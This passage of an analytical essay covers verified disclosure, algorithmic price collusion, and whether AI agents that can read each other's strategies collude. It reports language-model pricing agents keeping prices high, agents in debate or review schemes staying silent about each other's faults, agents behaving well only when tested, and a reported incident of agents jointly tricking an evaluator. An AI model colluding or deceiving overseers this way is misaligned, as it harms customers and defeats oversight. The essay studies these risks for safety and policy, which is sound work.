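Even a model that accepts this reasoning should apply it only when the score predicts the opponent's choice. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to the score when the researchers said it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised it as noise, but sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. A rival could exploit such models with a made-up score, and Kundu and colleagues warn against using scores that agents can't verify.

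Models also overestimated their similarity when they judged it themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, different models often gave different answers. When the researchers based the similarity score on how often the answers agreed, the models almost always defected. When each model instead rated the similarity after reading another's answers and reasoning, the ratings were high. These ratings led the models to cooperate more and obtain about 62% of the possible gain, although their answers were no more alike.

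### Disclosing private information on conditions

An agent with full access to its opponent's strategy may still lack facts that only the opponent knows. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries disputing territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and if Country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak.

Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each country 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong Country 2 expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war and rejects any smaller share, while a weak one would accept 0.2. Country 1 can offer 0.6 and keep 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when Country 2 is weak and expects 0.2 from war when Country 2 is strong. The low offer is better for Country 1 if the chance of a strong army is below two thirds, so a strong Country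 2 ends up in a war that both would rather avoid.

Country 2 could let inspectors verify its strength, but they would also discover a weak point. Country 1 could then offer exactly 0.6 and attack the weak point as well, so a strong Country 2 keeps the inspectors out. Game theorists have shown that players who can prove their private information will often reveal it, because silence makes others suspect the worst, but here the weak point keeps a strong Country 2 from doing so.

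Conditional disclosure solves the problem by letting a player make what it reveals depend on what the other side has committed to do. For example, Country 2's program could admit the inspectors only if Country 1's program is committed to offer 0.65 and not exploit the weak point. A strong Country 2 then gets 0.65 instead of 0.6, and Country 1 keeps 0.35 instead of the 0.2 it expects from war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for commitments of this kind. Any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium if each player expects, given what it knows, at least as much as it could secure if the others cooperated to punish it. The punishers share their private information with each other but not with the player they are punishing. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, which does not assume verified disclosure, covers only outcomes in which no player would gain by lying about its information.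 Verification removes that restriction, so players can always reach an efficient outcome, in which no player could do better without another doing worse.

In the proof, players disclose only to others with exactly the right commitments, which makes cooperation as fragile as CliqueBot's. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also give a version based on εGroundedFairBot. Each program runs the others to check whether they disclose their information and follow the plan, but sometimes discloses or follows the plan without completing these checks. The programs use shared random numbers to do this at the same time, which prevents an endless chain of simulations. A deviator can gain at most

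*u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. With ε at 0.01, this is about 2% of *u*. The programs also can't see how deep in the chain they are. Otherwise, a program could cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game, just as the sales agent behaves well only on test orders.

Sharing code creates another problem if the code contains the private information, because the other side can then read it without disclosing anything in return. A principal could keep this information in a separate module and publish only the code for its strategy. Alternatively, the agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside. An enclave could in principle serve as the box, but both sides would have to trust the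 chip's manufacturer. Even inside the box, independently trained neural networks might not be able to interpret each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated in advance.

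## Safety risks and the choice of who may read what

Mutual cooperation is good for the two principals, whose payoffs are the only ones considered so far, but it can harm other people. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma describes two suppliers deciding whether to keep their prices high. If both do, each earns 3 instead of 1, and their customers pay more. This kind of cooperation is collusion, because it benefits the agents and defeats the purpose of setting them against each other. Customers rely on suppliers to undercut one another, and a company that has two AI agents check each other's work relies on each to report the other's faults.

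### Pricing software that reacts to rivals

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) tracked hourly prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change a price within an hour, one changed prices daily, and two changed them only early on Sunday mornings. The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones' price changes. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

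Their model explains why fast software can raise everyone's prices. Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, firm 1 sells 1 − *p*₁ + *p*₂ units and firm 2 sells 1 − *p*₂ + *p*₁.

1. If both firms set prices at the same time, firm 1 earns *p*₁(1 − *p*₁ + *p*₂), so its best price is (1 + *p*₂)/2. The same is true for firm 2, so both charge 1 and earn 1.
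2. Firm 2 now installs software that always charges its best response, (1 + *p*₁)/2. Firm 1 still sets its price by hand, and knows how the software will react.
3. Firm 1's profit becomes *p*₁(1.5 − 0.5*p*₁), which is highest when it charges 1.5.
4. The software charges 1.25. Firm 1 earns 1.125 and firm 2 earns about 1.56.

Both firms gain without colluding or punishing each other. Firm 1 has less reason to cut its price because it knows the software will lower its own price in response. Firm 1 acts as the leader in a Stackelberg game, although here the follower gains more. Firm 1 even has a reason to stay slow, since prices would fall back to 1 if both firms could update equally often.

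The result requires that customers see the products as substitutes, that a firm's best response to a rival's higher price is to raise its own, and that firm 2 leaves its pricing to the software. The example also makes the effect look large because the firms' combined sales stay at two units at all of these prices. A fuller model that Brown and MacKay fitted to the five retailers implied that pricing technology had raised average prices by 5%.

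Prices can rise further if both firms use software. Suppose each firm's rule is to charge 1 plus a third of the rival's price. Both prices then settle at 1.5. In the full example by Brown and MacKay, some customers buy nothing if both prices rise above 1.5, so a single owner of both firms would charge 1.5. A firm that faces this rule and charges *p* earns *p*(2 − 2*p*/3), which is highest at 1.5, so neither firm gains by changing its rule. The competitive rule from step 2 is not stable in this way, because if one firm uses it, the other does better by charging 1.5, as firm 1 did.

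Some pairs of rules never reach a stable outcome. On Amazon, one bookseller's software set the price of a book at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, until the book was priced at nearly $24 million.

### Sellers who can decode each other's rules

The software in these examples reads prices, but its owner may also work out the rival's pricing rule. In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, Salcedo (2016) studied firms that commit to pricing algorithms for a time while their rivals gradually discover them. He concluded that, within certain parameter ranges, joint profits always end up close to a monopolist's.

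In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) let a seller test how its rival's software reacts to each possible price before the seller chooses its own rule. With ten possible prices, the test takes at most ten quick price changes. The payoffs below come from Lamba and Zhuk's (2026) *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges high** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
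| **A charges low** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A's software always charges the low price, and the two sellers take turns revising their rules.

1. B installs a rule that matches A's price. This costs B nothing, because both sellers would have charged the low price anyway.
2. When A can next revise its rule, it tests B's software and finds that B will match any price. A is therefore choosing between 2 and 1, and picks the high price.
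3. A also installs a matching rule. If it simply fixed the high price, B could undercut it at the next revision and leave it with 0.
4. Both sellers now match each other at the high price. A seller that switched to the low price would earn 1 instead of 2.

Charging the low price forever is an equilibrium in an ordinary repeated game, but not when sellers can read each other's pricing rules, because a seller can then change its rival's future choice by installing a new rule. Lamba and Zhuk proved that for two common models of demand, the high price is the only equilibrium outcome when there are two possible prices. With more prices, both sellers earn at least the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns roughly its share of monopoly profit or more.

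These results assume that software matches a price cut before the cut has won many customers, and that each seller considers only the rival's current rule and ignores earlier ones. The supplement drops the second assumption. Let β be the weight that a seller puts on what happens after the next revision. At β = 0.4 the high price is still the only outcome, but at β = 0.85 many outcomes are possible, including permanently low prices.

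Realistic values of β are higher still. With interest at 5% a year, a seller that revises its rule five times a year has a β of about 0.99, while a β of 0.5 means revising once in 20 years. Salcedo's claim that collusion is inevitable applies when revisions are very rare. Lamba and Zhuk reply that at high β, sellers can keep prices low only by following implausibly intricate sequences of rules. Their reply relies on a judgement about how sellers would behave, so under the theory, collusion through decoded rules is likely but not certain.

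Evidence from real markets only partly fits the theory. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins in local duopolies of German petrol stations rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Step 2 of the first example predicts higher prices even with a single adopter, so the stations whose margins rose may have been colluding, or using rules that responded to each other.

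### Language models as sellers

Language models can keep prices high without being told to cooperate. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly. They prompted "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to focus on immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
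|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent, one simpler learning algorithm that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The result for unequal data is the most relevant to deciding who should see what. An agent that can't see its rival's price cuts can't punish them, which gives the rival less reason to keep prices high. But the experiment limited only one seller's view, so it doesn't show what would happen if neither could see the other's past prices.

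*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether mixing models from different companies prevents collusion. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods, each seeing the last 20 periods of everyone's prices. The competitive price was 1.33. At the monopoly price of 2.05, each seller earned 0.20 per period, but a seller that cut its price to 1.50 could raise its profit to 0.34 and reduce each rival's to 0.08.

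When all four sellers used the same model, Claude markets captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none, but their customers didn't benefit, because prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones on average, and only the mix with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the uniform markets of the same models, because Gemini opened with high prices and the others priced just below it. Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in these markets, so the firm that raises prices may not profit most.

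Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so these percentages may not apply to stronger models. In both studies the agents saw prices but not code, so agents can collude without reading each other's programs. Neither study tested whether reading them would raise prices further.

### What competition law can reach

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, but two sellers whose software has learned to match prices may never have made one. Lamba and Zhuk quote a 2018 argument by the economist Joseph Harrington that collusion by programs that choose their own pricing rules does not violate US law. Sethi (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that such collusion does count as a tacit agreement. On this view, courts could order firms to avoid anticompetitive algorithms without having to control prices or hide public price information.

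Enforcement has focused on software and data that competitors share. Keppo and colleagues describe the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, as targeting the information-sharing that makes coordination possible. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Neither approach clearly covers two sellers that write their own software and work out each other's rules from public prices.

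Sharing a vendor can also weaken competition without any conspiracy. Harrington (2024) quotes a warning from the UK's competition authority that prices could rise if much of an industry used a single algorithm. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) explains that firms whose algorithms make similar errors are less uncertain about each other's prices. Firms might choose the same model because it is the best available, which makes it hard to show that they meant to collude.

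### Agents that are meant to check each other

Some methods for keeping AI systems safe set one agent against another. In debate, two models argue, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In other schemes, one model reviews another's work. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if each agent is tempted to report the other but both prefer that neither does, the agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma. They cooperate by both staying silent, which is the outcome the overseer wants to prevent.

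With the standard payoffs, an agent earns 5 if it alone reports, 3 if neither does, 1 if both do and 0 if only its partner does. If the agents know nothing about each other, each does better by reporting, so both report to the overseer. If they can read each other's code, two copies of DupocBot both stay silent, and neither can gain by switching to a program that reports.

Visibility also determines whether the overseer can solve the problem with larger rewards. Suppose both agents plan to stay silent, but each will report if it foresees that the other will. If an agent switches to reporting and its partner foresees this with probability *v*, the agent earns 5 − 4*v* on average, by the same calculation as for similarity scores. Reporting is therefore better than staying silent only if *v* is below 1/2. Increasing the reward for a lone report from 5 to 9 raises this threshold to 3/4. But if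 *v* is 1, no reward for a lone report will help, because the partner always reports too. The overseer could instead give both agents a reward of more than 3 when both report. That removes the dilemma but may encourage false reports.

At the other extreme, an agent may be able to switch to reporting without changing anything its partner sees. If both agents can do this, the theorem on undetectable deviations applies, and the only pure equilibrium outcome is that both report. Keeping the reports confidential does not guarantee that the switch is undetectable, because a partner who can read an agent's code may predict a report before the agent makes it.

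The argument is weaker when agents have no temptation to report. Two copies of a model that want the same outcome may protect each other even if neither can read the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. The incident shows that agents can work together against an evaluator, but not that mutual transparency was the cause. Agents that give up their own runs for others may not be playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

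### From eight programs to large models

The evidence that visibility increases collusion comes mainly from the eight short programs in the experiments by Duclaux and colleagues. In those experiments, programs spread if they earned more. A company running an oversight scheme instead chooses which models take part and can replace a pair that stays silent too often.

Large models may also know little about each other beyond the fact that they share a base model. Even this could matter, since most of the models Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated when told that the other agent was just like them. But those models were playing an abstract game. When models check each other's work, cooperating could mean staying silent about a fault, which might conflict with their training in a way that cooperating in the game does not.

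Duclaux and colleagues expect collusion to rise with transparency in frontier models too, though they haven't tested this. They also expect research on the inner workings of neural networks to help agents predict one another. The tools that let a safety team read a model could therefore make collusion easier if other agents had access to them.

A direct test would vary what two large models know about each other, keep the rewards for reporting fixed, and count how often the models report faults planted by the experimenters. The closest experiments so far, on pricing, varied what agents knew about past prices, not about each other's strategies.

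### The case for readable strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner regard readable strategies as a safety advantage. When a language model writes its strategy as a program, people such as regulators and security teams can inspect and test the program before it runs, and researchers can in some cases formally verify it with theorem-proving software. The agent can still pursue its principal's interests, so safety doesn't depend on making it generous.

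Readable programs may also be easier to steer. In experiments, changing Kimi K2's instructions was enough to make it write less exploitative programs. DupocBot, which Critch and colleagues studied, rewards opponents whose code is easy to analyse. But better analysis can also end cooperation, as it does between two CupodBots.

An audit can miss collusion even when the code is short and contains nothing misleading. In the pricing example, the competitive rule is to charge 0.5 plus half of the rival's price, and the collusive rule is to charge 1 plus a third of it. Neither rule contains a threat or a punishment, and the collusive one responds less to the rival's price. To tell which one harms customers, an auditor has to know how demand responds to prices.

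Reading a language model's stated reasoning has similar limits. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found that it can't be the only safeguard against collusion among pricing agents. Auditors therefore also need to test what agents do. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* describes proposals to set up hubs that would test pricing algorithms and classify them as competitive or potentially collusive, and to ban algorithms that take rivals' actions as inputs. The ban would stop software from matching rivals' high prices, but also from responding to their discounts.

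Instructing agents not to collude may not reliably prevent collusion. According to Lee's summary, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that a prompt forbidding collusion did not reduce it, while an outside enforcement mechanism did. Keppo and colleagues, however, report that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. The two studies used different markets and prompts, so a regulator would have to test the system a firm plans to use.

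### Comparing the choices

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It lists information asymmetries and commitment problems among the causes. Letting agents read each other's code or policies can reduce both problems and so help prevent miscoordination and conflict, but it can make collusion more likely. The table compares the main choices and gives the basis for each judgement.

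| Choice | Exploitation | Threats | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can read the strategy | Greatest risk for a fixed policy (experiments) | Both threats and refusals become more credible (theory) | Easiest to sustain (theory and simulations of short programs) |
| Only auditors can read it | Rivals must learn from play unless the code leaks (argument) | Rivals can't verify commitments unless an auditor vouches for them (argument) | Harder to arrange through code and easier to investigate (argument) |
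| Nobody outside can read it | Rivals can still learn from play (experiments) | Rivals can't tell a binding threat from a bluff (argument) | Still possible when agents see past prices (experiments) |
| Open weights | Attackers can practise on a private copy (experiments) | Rivals can measure how often the model gives in (argument) | Both auditors and other agents can study the model (argument) |
| Identical agents | One exploit may work against all of them (argument) | Agents may all make the same excessive demand (argument) | Depends on the model and on how the alternatives differ (experiments) |

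Secrecy protects an owner less when rivals can play many matches, because strong rivals can learn much of what they need from the results, as they did in RevengeBench. Secrecy matters more when a single encounter decides a lot, because a rival has no earlier matches to learn from.

For most safety purposes, disclosure to auditors seems better than disclosure to rivals. An auditor can look for deception and collusion without giving competitors a policy to exploit. Some beneficial deals depend on rivals knowing something about each other, as in the parts trade, but each side may not need the other's full code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that a single number can support cooperation if it indicates whether both players submitted the intended policies. An auditor could provide that number for a supply contract and withhold it for a price-fixing scheme.

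Letting an auditor read the agents' code makes the auditor powerful. A careless auditor could leak strategies, and a corrupt one could run a cartel by certifying that each member's software will keep prices high. The parties would also have to trust that the audited code is the code that runs. No experiment has compared the same agents under full disclosure, disclosure to auditors and secrecy, so the case for auditors rests mostly on reasoning about who needs which information.

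Releasing a model's weights openly goes further than disclosure to current rivals, because the owner can't withdraw them once others have copies. Anyone can then search for weaknesses without the owner noticing, whereas a company that serves a closed model can monitor queries and change the model. The attack on KataGo illustrates the risk, although the attackers needed only the network's outputs. Open weights also let outsiders find and report flaws. Keppo and colleagues chose an open model so that others could repeat their experiments without relying on a company's hidden system.

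Publishing weights doesn't reveal a principal's whole strategy, since the prompt, private data and later training may remain secret. A rival with the weights can measure how the base model tends to respond to threats, but still can't be sure how a particular agent built on it will respond. To protect an agent in competition, a principal can therefore build on an open model and keep its own changes private, but it has to disclose those changes, at least to an auditor, if it wants to prove a commitment.

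Variety among agents does not reliably prevent collusion. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm reduced collusion, as did giving sellers different time horizons. Pairing a large model with a smaller one barely reduced it, and Lee found that some mixtures of companies' models raised prices more than using the same model for every seller did. Even if a regulator required competitors to use different vendors, one model could still set a high price and the others could follow it.
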